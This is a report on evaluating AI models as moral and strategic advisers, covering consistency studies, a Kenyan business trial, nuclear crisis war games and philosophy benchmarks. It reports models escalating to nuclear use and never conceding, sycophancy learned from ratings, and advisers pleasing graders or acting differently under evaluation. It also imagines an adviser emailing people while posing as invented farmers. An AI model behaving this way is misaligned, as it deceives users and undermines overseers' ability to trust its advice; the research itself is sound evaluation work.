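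Lee and colleagues found some direct evidence that moral language is a poor sign of good reasoning. They looked at 517 cases in which a model had contradicted itself by recommending inaction twice and then tried again, thinking step by step. In its new reasoning, the model mentioned moral principles in 61% of the cases where it became consistent and in 62% of those where it switched to recommending action both times, which is just as contradictory. Someone who read either explanation alone would probably have found it thoughtful.

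### Which values the advice favours

Even consistent, well-reasoned advice must put some values ahead of others. Chen and colleagues studied this with 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and advice from men and women. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option in a dilemma. For someone deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the values were fulfilment and stability. The researchers grouped 2,288 such labels into four broad types. Then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between the options.

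All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in every forum. About 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so the order can't explain most of the pattern. This finding is compatible with the altruism that Cheung and colleagues found in models, since a model could tell people to save water for their neighbours and also to leave their home town for a better job.

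Favoring growth isn't a mistake in itself, and many people who write to a careers forum may need encouragement to leave. The concern is that everyone gets advice with the same slant. A columnist who always tells people to follow their dreams influences one newspaper's readers, who can also read other columnists. But when three models from different companies all favor growth, asking another chatbot does little to correct the slant.

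An adviser should also learn what matters to the particular user. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to be family doctors. A good assistant would look for another doctor who explains things well, rather than just another family doctor.

Their benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model sees 5 to 40 choices in which a user always prefers, say, an AI agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. Then the researchers swap the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user will stick with the value or the style. Random guessing would choose the value half the time. Nine models chose it in only 30% of trials on average, and more examples made no difference. Larger models did slightly worse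 than smaller ones. Instructing the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure only to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The result seems less damning than it looks. The past choices fit both explanations equally well, so predicting from style isn't strictly an error, and some users may care about style. Ashkinaze and colleagues also had people check the materials, but told them the user's values first, so there is no human score to compare with 30%. The models also did well when told which values the options represented, but had difficulty inferring the value from behaviour. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and later models may be better at this. For now, users who want advice that fits their values should probably state them.

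### What the advice does to people

Chatbots' advice seems to influence what people do, or at least what they think. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that an early version of ChatGPT contradicted itself on moral questions and still influenced users' judgments. Cheung and colleagues didn't test for this influence, and Maier told Dolan that it is still unknown how much the biases they found sway people in practice.

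The rating studies provide little evidence about it either, because they didn't follow anyone who took the advice to see whether things went better. They are also badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because people judged advice to a stranger. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) traces sycophancy to training that rewards models for matching users' beliefs, even false ones. Suppose a man writes that he refused to visit his mother in hospital after a quarrel. He may give a high mark to an answer that takes his side, even if a stranger would give it a low one. If developers then train the model on marks from users like him, it will learn to take the writer's side.

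Cheung and colleagues' last study suggests that this sort of training can also cause less obvious faults. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found that the one trained to be a good chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the one without that training did not. Maier concluded that asking people how much they like a model's answers isn't enough to detect such biases. High ratings show that an answer is clear, considerate and convincing to someone who doesn't have to live with the result, but the model might still have given different advice if the user had asked the opposite question.

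Users can easily check whether a model's advice changes with the wording of the question. Someone thinking of leaving their job could ask in one conversation whether they should leave and in a new one whether they should stay, and have the model explain its decision in its own words each time. If the answers conflict, they give the person no reason to leave or to stay. Advice that stays the same has passed a test that none of the raters could apply.

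## How good is the strategic advice of language models?

Strategic advice is about what to pursue and what to give up when the outcome is uncertain, such as whether a shopkeeper should open a second branch or a president should answer a threat with force. Researchers can sometimes judge this advice by its results, which they can't do with most moral advice. A shopkeeper who follows bad advice will tend to make less money, even if they liked the advice at the time.

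### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct evidence, from a field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. The experiment gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant based on GPT-4 and measured the effect on revenues and profits.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. Businesses that were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that were doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average to a gain of 2.5%, which is hard to detect because small firms' profits vary so much.

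The struggling owners differed from the others in which suggestions they chose to act on. Neither the quality of their questions nor the quality of the answers they got seems to explain the split. Looking back at the experiment, the HBS AI Institute at Harvard asks whether someone who gets five ideas from an AI and picks the wrong one is better off than with no AI.

A simple model shows when they would be. Suppose a suggestion that suits the business raises profits by $G$, one that doesn't lowers them by $L$, and the owner picks a suitable one with probability $p$. The expected change in profits is

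$$pG - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only if $p > L/(G+L)$. If a good choice adds 20% and a bad one costs 15%, the owner has to choose well at least 43% of the time just to break even. An owner who chooses well 80% of the time gains 13% on average, and one who chooses well 20% of the time loses 8%. These numbers are made up, but they produce roughly the pattern in Kenya even though both owners get identical advice. Experts who graded the assistant's answers would have given both conversations the same mark.

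GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer unsuitable suggestions. That should help struggling owners most, since they are the ones who act on such suggestions. But owners still have to choose which advice to follow, and many more people now face that problem. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of the research, cites a survey in which 47% of people who founded a business in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share in 2023. The review also concludes that the effects depend on the entrepreneur's expertise and how they use AI.

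Some newer work therefore tries to improve users' own skills as well as the advice they get. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI system called Vantage wrote business plans that scored 67.6% on average, compared with 60.5% for students who didn't. The comparison involved only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The true gain could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 14 points. A plan that scores well also may not lead to a profitable business.

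*Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that an AI-written plan may contain a wrong price or a product the owner doesn't sell. Its tool links each claim in the plan to what the owner typed, and 14 workshop participants used it to check their plans and then discussed them with each other. This should help owners catch invented facts, though it would help less if the plan is accurate but unwise.

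### Playing the leader in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can't run randomised trials of nuclear crises, so they simulate them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its own abilities, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so models could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

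The models were very willing to use nuclear weapons. In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, or went beyond it:

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
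| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column probably overstates how often the models fired weapons. Threatening strategic strikes ranks higher on the scale than tactical use, so a model that went straight to the threat without firing any weapons would count in both columns.

Deadlines made a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against other models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, partly because it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness.

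No model made a concession during the tournament, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions taken.

The models' private reasoning is relevant to the idea that wisdom depends on metacognition. On one turn, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened strategic nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of the situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", and carried on as before. Johnson and colleagues want AI systems to check whether a plan is plausible before acting on it. Both models did something like this, but it didn't change their actions.

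### What escalation says about advice

These results don't show that a language model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. The models were trying to win a game that always had a winner, and a nuclear strike could win it outright. In a real war, the winner might lose its cities. Claude won every game that had no deadline by escalating further than its opponents, so escalation was often good play under these rules. The instructions also encouraged escalation. One leader's profile was risk-tolerant, and some scenarios warned the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

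No people played the same game, so Payne's study can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts, using a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. But those models are now several generations old. The effect of deadlines is also less certain than it looks, because each deadline came with its own scenario and Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the two.

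Still, some of the results should worry anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it very cautious, but real crises usually have deadlines, or feel as if they do.

The missing concessions matter too, because much of an adviser's value lies in the options it suggests. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended partly because Kennedy privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, an option that an adviser who never considered concessions would have missed. But the simulation is weaker evidence about advice than it seems, because it recorded only one chosen action per turn. A model that would never choose a concession as a player might still list several if a president asked for options.

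Accidents are a further reason for caution. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, once describing its strikes as strictly limited, but the simulation's accident rule raised it to all-out nuclear war. If each turn near the top of the scale carried a 5% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one over ten turns would be about 40%. A wise adviser would consider this risk when judging how safe it is to stop just short of all-out war.

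The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, has tested something closer to advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to recommend what a country should do in 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Swapping the countries' names produced 66,473 questions.

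Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Jensen and colleagues treat the difference between countries as a bias. In some cases it could be reasonable, since countries differ in their allies and their power, but a British official would want to know about it either way.

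Jensen and colleagues say that their benchmark has no ground truth. Escalation is sometimes right, and a model that always recommended peace talks would have given Poland bad advice in September 1939. So the benchmark can show that models tend to recommend different things, but not which gives better advice.

All seven models date from 2024, and the companies' newer models may behave differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the more restrained models in this benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic strikes more often than either rival in Payne's games. The newer model may be more aggressive, or playing to win may bring out aggression that a request for a single recommendation doesn't. A foreign ministry would have to test the exact model it planned to use, on the sort of question it planned to ask.

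### Choosing what to research

AI research is a better place to study priorities because researchers often learn within days whether an experiment was worth running. AI research also shows how much depends on who sets the goal.

Models now do extremely well when people set the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, a team of AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably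 about ten times as long as the two people, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

Anthropic also tested whether models can choose a good next step. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64% of the time.

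The improvement is probably real, but the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor choice, and acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Suppose researchers make 1,000 such decisions and go wrong in 100 of them. A model that would have done better in 64 of those 100, but worse in 90 of the other 900, would slow the research down if the gains and losses were about the same size. The test didn't include decisions like those other 900.

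In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for outsiders to track how much of this work AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task, roughly, when it can do most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models rated how automated each kind of task was.

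This is rapid progress, but mostly in carrying out research rather than deciding what to research. For example, Claude can lead a comparison of ten training methods when a researcher has chosen that task. *When AI builds itself*, which covers the period up to May 2026, says large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose.

Outside evidence doesn't settle whether those gaps have since closed. The evaluation group METR investigated Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Better priorities could have contributed, but so could running the same experiments much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment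 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### When the advice is likely to help

The speed of feedback seems to explain much of the difference between these cases. A model that is speeding up code can try a change, time it and try again within minutes, so a bad idea does little harm. A Kenyan shopkeeper may need months to notice that a new price was a mistake. A charitable foundation that funds malaria research might wait ten years for results, and even then it won't know what the applicants it rejected would have achieved. A model's skill at choosing the next experiment is therefore only weak evidence that it would choose grants well.

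The models also had different amounts of context. In Anthropic's test, they could read everything the researcher had done up to the wrong turn. A business assistant mostly depends on what the owner thinks to mention, which may not include the shop next door having just cut its prices. A foundation's staff may know that an applicant's last project failed because of a quarrel, but that won't be in the application. An adviser without such facts can only suggest what usually works.

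Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. As in Kenya, people who were already good at something seem to have got more out of the AI.

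This is a problem because the people who most need strategic advice may be the worst at choosing among suggestions. The adviser could instead recommend a single option. In the earlier example, if the adviser's top suggestion suits the business 60% of the time, owners who followed it would gain 6% on average, compared with an 8% loss for the owner who chooses badly and a 13% gain for the owner who chooses well. The weaker owner would therefore do better with the recommendation, and the stronger one with the full list. But owners would have to know which kind they are, and a struggling owner may misjudge that too.

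## How could anyone check the quality of wise advice?

Unlike a shopkeeper, the minister deciding on the gene drive may never find out whether the advice was good. If the minister takes an AI adviser's recommendation and runs the island trial, nobody will see what a national release would have done.

Results can also mislead, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. Suppose one adviser's recommendations work out 70% of the time and another's 60%. A tester would need about 350 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few ministers make that many comparable decisions. A useful warning can also look like a mistake because people acted on it, as with the central bank's inflation forecast.

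A tester could ask experts instead, but experts disagree about many of the hardest questions. Walker (2022) argues that a certain kind of sceptic about philosophical disputes can be sure of being more accurate than the average philosopher. Suppose philosophers divide evenly among four rival theories, exactly one of which is true, and each philosopher accepts one theory and rejects the other three. A quarter of them are right about all four theories and the rest are right about two, for an average of 2.5. A sceptic who rejects all four is right about three. A test that counted true beliefs would therefore favour an adviser that never endorsed anything, even though such an adviser couldn't help a minister who has to choose.

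### Hiding the answer from the model

Cotton-Barratt's "science of philosophy" requires test questions whose answers people know but are absent from the model's training data. Historical questions can meet this requirement if the model is trained only on text that predates the answers.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget later events doesn't reliably remove the influence of that knowledge, especially when the later event is only causally related to the question. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 1913 might advise against Russian government bonds because its training data covers the revolution, even if its answer never mentions one.

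Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into the text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and a set of 2,344 events for testing its knowledge and checking for information from after its cut-off.

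Forethought suggests using models like these to test which scenario-planning methods are most informative. A researcher could describe the crisis of July 1914 to the 1913 model and ask it to advise a foreign minister, with and without first telling it to imagine that the plan has failed. If the extra step led the model to warn more often that a local war could spread through the alliances, that would be some evidence for the step. But these models are small, and a procedure that helps one of them might harm a much more capable adviser, as analysts' techniques did with some models. History also records only the results of choices people made, so if the model advised Austria-Hungary not to send its ultimatum to Serbia, nobody could check what would have happened.

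Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, apply the idea to values. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st, as stand-ins for the people of the time. Each model's answers to a set of moral questions become a list of 19 numbers, $\phi$. To score an adviser $a$ against the people of a century $h$, they measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

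$$\frac{\phi(a)\cdot\phi(h)}{\lVert\phi(a)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(h)\rVert}$$

One test is whether the adviser can keep up as values change, and another is whether it can anticipate later values. In a third test, the stand-ins for people also learn from the adviser's answers, so an adviser with outdated values can keep theirs from progressing.

The method that scored highest in the prediction test, at 31.7, retrained the adviser on each century's values without predicting anything. Methods that extrapolated the trend scored between 5.1 and 31.3, though one of them did best under a different training technique. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. All the models started from Llama 3, so even the 13th-century one had probably been trained on text about the abolition of slavery.

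A better version of the test would still treat later opinion as the right answer. Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction counts as progress. On a German version, an adviser in 1913 could have scored well by predicting what many Germans would believe in 1938. A popular adviser could also score well by influencing what people later believe.

Later opinion is still some evidence of what is right. Opponents of slavery won partly through arguments that look sound today, and people who came later had heard more of the objections. But agreement with later opinion seems to count as evidence only to the extent that people changed their minds for good reasons. A tester could check whether the adviser found both the conclusion and those reasons, but someone would then have to judge whether the reasons are good.

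### Questions that experts can mark

Even in a disputed subject, some questions have agreed answers. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes Newcomb's problem, the standard example in decision theory. A predictor examines someone and then presents two boxes. The transparent one contains $1,000. The opaque one contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The person can take just the opaque box or both boxes.

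If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box because it considers what a choice is evidence of, while causal decision theory favours taking both because it counts only what a choice causes. Philosophers have argued about this in print since 1969.

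Anyone who understands causal decision theory can mark an answer about what it recommends, even though nobody can mark an answer about which theory is right. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, separates these two kinds of question. The research group Epoch AI explains that 407 of the questions have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and don't affect the score. Guessing gets 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so the test can no longer distinguish the best models from each other.

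The attitude questions show why agreement between models is weak evidence. According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to take one box, and a test in June 2025 found that every model did. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that a model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct after practising games where it could cooperate with a copy of itself or betray it. Training can change a model's view without giving it an argument for the new one, so models may agree only because developers trained them in similar ways.

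Experts can't mark any part of most of the minister's questions this easily. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) therefore have experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about a moral theory can often still agree that a particular objection to it misses the point.

One argument in the dataset is meant to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises. It is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise is only about what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 called it devastating and gave it 0.9. The better objection is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people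 ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

The dataset now has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of about 85, because the experts' own ratings vary. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model that shared Cooper's blind spots would score higher as a result. In an earlier version, the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong and model-written ones tended to be weak, so Cooper and colleagues warned that a model might score well just by recognising the style.

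### Contradictions

A tester can sometimes prove that an adviser has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose the adviser gives a 20% chance that the neighbours will object to the gene drive. In a separate conversation, it gives a 30% chance that they will object and close the border. Whenever both things happen, the first has happened too, so

$$P(A) \geq P(A \text{ and } B)$$

and the adviser has broken this rule by 10 points. At least one of the estimates must therefore be wrong by 5 points or more. Preferences allow a similar check. If the adviser prefers the island trial to a national release, a release to a refusal, and a refusal to the island trial, no ranking fits all three answers.

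Cooper and colleagues built a benchmark called ACCoRD from rules like these. Models generated nearly 14,000 rules, and the researchers checked and approved the 567 that count towards the score. Separate copies of a model answer the related questions, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions by default.

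Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because consistent answers can still be wrong. An adviser could give probabilities of 20% and 10% when the true figures are 70% and 60%. The doctors in Panama may have had consistent beliefs about ants, beds and fever. Developers could also train an adviser to be consistent, but this might only make it repeat the same error in every conversation.

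Cooper and colleagues combine the three benchmarks into one index, giving 60% of the weight to rated arguments and 20% each to consistency and decision theory. The highest realistic score is about 91, because rated arguments have a ceiling of 85 and the other two have a ceiling of 100. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so newer models are probably closer to the ceiling.

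### Marking the reasoning

Johnson and colleagues want tests of wisdom to cover both an adviser's answer and how the adviser reached it. They would start from tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. In these tasks, someone reads about a social dilemma, or a choice between things that seem impossible to compare, and reflects on what should happen next. Raters then score the reflection against criteria fixed in advance.

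The tasks would need to be adapted for AI. Models have probably read the published versions, so testers would have to write new ones, with enough detail to resemble a real situation. Johnson and colleagues would include decisions that AI agents may face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Humans could score the responses, or other models could if their scores matched the humans'.

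There is some evidence that models can do part of this marking. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) tested a method that compares a model's reasons for a verdict with reasons people gave. A fairly weak marking model gave scores similar to those of a much stronger one, and the ranking of the tested models stayed much the same on a second set of tasks (a rank correlation of 0.85). The method probably works because matching two lists of reasons is easy. But it gives an adviser no credit for a good reason that nobody put on the list, and such reasons may be the most valuable.

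A marker can also look for a mismatch between the reasoning and the recommendation. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) distinguishes several types. In "reasoning reversal", the answer differs from the conclusion the reasoning reached. In "reasoning abandonment", the model raises a consideration and then ignores it in its answer, as when an adviser notes that the neighbours haven't consented, then recommends a release without mentioning them again. "Perfunctory reasoning" is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer.

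These checks catch careless work, but an explanation can match a conclusion without having produced it. As with the analysts' matrices, a better test is to change something important and see whether the advice changes.

### Critics and debates

Another approach is to have one model criticise the advice and another defend it, and let a judge decide. When the question has a known answer, researchers can test this method by counting how often the judge is right. For other questions, the method depends heavily on whether the judge can recognise a good criticism.

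Cooper and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier by asking each one to rate critiques of the same text. They measured how often a model put two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes about critiques that an expert had rated very differently. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146 and GPT-5 0.080. GPT-5's error was less than half that of random ratings, which makes it useful but not accurate enough to settle a dispute alone.

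In a later version of the method, a model writes the objections too, and a second model rates each one using the experts' ratings of other objections to the same text. Cooper and colleagues say these ratings are fairly accurate. It would then take little effort to collect hundreds of objections to the minister's plan and read only the highest-rated.

Debate can fail even with a good judge, because a long argument may contain an error that neither the critic nor the judge can locate. Wei Dai, who is known for work in cryptography and was a judge in the AI Impacts competition, raises a more basic doubt in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can settle a debate. Philosophy may have no fixed number of rounds after which every question is settled, because someone can always produce a new argument.

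Dai compares philosophy to a computer program that may revise its answer at any time. The program will eventually stop at the right answer, but nobody can tell whether its current answer is the last. In the earlier malaria example, the points about lost immunity and the stockpile of medicine each reversed the conclusion, and nothing showed whether another point would reverse it again.

Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into proposing new ideas, evaluating existing ones, and changing how one does both based on experience. The rated arguments test only evaluation, which Dai thinks may be the easiest of the three for a machine to learn. There is little training data on how people come up with ideas, and nobody can directly observe how experience changes a philosopher's standards.

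A commenter on the post proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning, then checking them against each other and against human reasoning the models hadn't seen. Dai replied that testers could easily miss an error they didn't know to look for. Every model might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody has discovered yet. This objection applies to every method here, and adding more test questions of the same kinds won't resolve it.

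Dai wants people to understand what they are doing in philosophy about as well as they do in mathematics or science. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai reports little progress and says almost no one else is working on the problem. One acquaintance was fairly sure of having a solution but was too busy to publish it. A commenter doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, and Dai accepted that this was possible. If the commenter is right, testers could still find contradictions and false claims in an adviser's philosophy, but beyond that, they could only check whether it helps people with problems they care about.

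### From questions with answers to questions without

An adviser will build up a track record on questions that do get answers. The minister needs to know how much this says about the rest. Suppose that before any tests there is a 40% chance that an adviser is good at both kinds of question, a 30% chance that it is good only at the checkable kind, and a 30% chance that it is bad at both. A long run of correct answers rules out the last possibility. The chance that the adviser is good at both rises to

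$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.3} \approx 57\%$$

and stays there however many more checkable questions it gets right. To raise it further, the minister needs some reason to think that the two skills go together.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. If he is right, an adviser that is excellent at mathematics has more in common with a good philosopher than Dai's account suggests.

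Some of the skill that models show in mathematics evidently transfers to judgment, but less than you would expect from their mathematical results. Cooper and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were also better at judging philosophical arguments. But letting the same model reason for longer, which has helped so much with mathematics and code, sometimes improved its judgments of critiques and sometimes made them worse. Their best guess is that developers train this reasoning on problems with checkable answers and that it doesn't carry over well. They also cite a METR report from early 2026, which found AI agents exceptionally strong where progress is easy to verify and significantly worse than human experts in judgment.

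Forethought sees the same problem in scenario planning. If a system writes scenarios about 2030, nobody can check them until 2030. Testers can try the system on past events, look for contradictions or ask experts, but none of these methods fully shows whether a scenario captures what drives events or is just a coherent story. Forethought thinks that seeing which parts of a scenario come true could gradually help people judge how much to trust the rest.

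Using the answers we can check to judge the ones we can't seems reasonable when they differ only in timing. If an adviser correctly expects the neighbours to complain this year, that is decent evidence for trusting its view of how they will behave in five years, but very weak evidence for trusting its view of whether their consent should matter. It also helps if the adviser can't tell which answers anyone will check, because then it can't be careful only with those.

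### When the adviser knows what the examiner wants

Training can teach a model to please its grader instead of doing the task well. Cooper and colleagues worried that more capable models might be worse at judging arguments if developers had trained them harder to please users. Their results for models from 2025 and earlier didn't show this, but those models had no examples of the experts' ratings to imitate. An adviser may more easily guess what a ministry's graders want.

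An adviser that had learned to please graders could do well on most of the tests above. It will write humbly if raters reward humility, and list many considerations if a judge model scores long lists highly. Questions about past events, such as those of 1914, are safer because the facts don't depend on graders' preferences, but they cover only a small part of what the minister wants to know.

A model's actions may also differ from its stated judgment. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and then threatened strategic strikes. The same could happen with ethical judgments. Suppose the ministry asks its adviser whether it would be wrong to invent public support for the gene drive, and the adviser answers yes. Later, when instructed to win over the neighbours by email, the adviser might write to them posing as three invented farmers.

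A written exam would miss this problem, which matters most if the ministry lets its adviser act on its behalf.

A test of conduct can mislead too, because a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, as Anthropic notes about its own audits. Anthropic also warns against reading much into how often a failure appears when researchers have searched for the conditions that produce it. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but the ministry would need to test ordinary cases to estimate how common it is.

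### A test plan for the minister's adviser

Suppose the ministry has six months to decide whether to use one particular adviser. It could run six tests, after writing down which results would make it say no:

| Test | What the ministry does | What should count against the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Asks 300 questions about malaria and diplomacy that resolve within months | It does worse than the ministry's current forecasters |
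| Contradictions | Asks 200 sets of related questions in separate conversations | It contradicts itself on points that its recommendations depend on |
| Reasons | Gives it 30 unpublished past decisions, then changes one crucial fact in each | Its advice stays the same when the change should reverse it |
| Critics | Pays ecologists, and uses a rival company's model, to attack its advice | They find serious errors that it can't correct |
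| Pressure | Tells half the copies that the minister wants a release and half that the minister opposes one | Its recommendation follows the minister's wishes |
| Conduct | Has it handle realistic correspondence in a closed system | It breaks rules that it endorsed when asked |

The ministry shouldn't average the results. An adviser that forecasts superbly but tells ministers what they want to hear could still get a good average, and so could one that breaks its own rules.

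The ministry also shouldn't take too much reassurance from six passes. If a bad adviser had a 30% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all six less than once in a thousand times. But if the adviser has learned to recognise tests, the results may not be independent, and its chance of passing all six could be close to 30%. The ministry should therefore hide some tests in ordinary work, for example by adding invented cases to the adviser's daily requests.

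If the adviser passes, the ministry could begin with decisions it can reverse. Johnson and colleagues think testing in advance can't replace experience, so they want the move into real use to be slow. Each month a panel could pick some recommendations at random and spend several days on each, looking for missing options as well as mistakes. If the panel found no serious errors in 100 recommendations, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for choosing which villages to survey first, but not for releasing a gene drive that nobody can recall.

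If the adviser fails, the ministry can tell the developer what went wrong, but it should write new questions before testing the next version. Otherwise the developer could train the adviser on the old questions, and it might pass without becoming any wiser.

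## Should AI advise people or judge in their place?

Even if an adviser passes the ministry's tests, the ministry still has to decide how much authority to give it. The table shows four arrangements for the gene drive, each giving the AI more authority than the one above:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the minister does |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Asks what the neighbours have agreed to, but gives no verdict | Works out an answer |
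| Adviser | Recommends the island trial | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Default | Schedules the trial for next month | Can cancel it before then |
| Decider | Grants or refuses the licence | Lives with the result |

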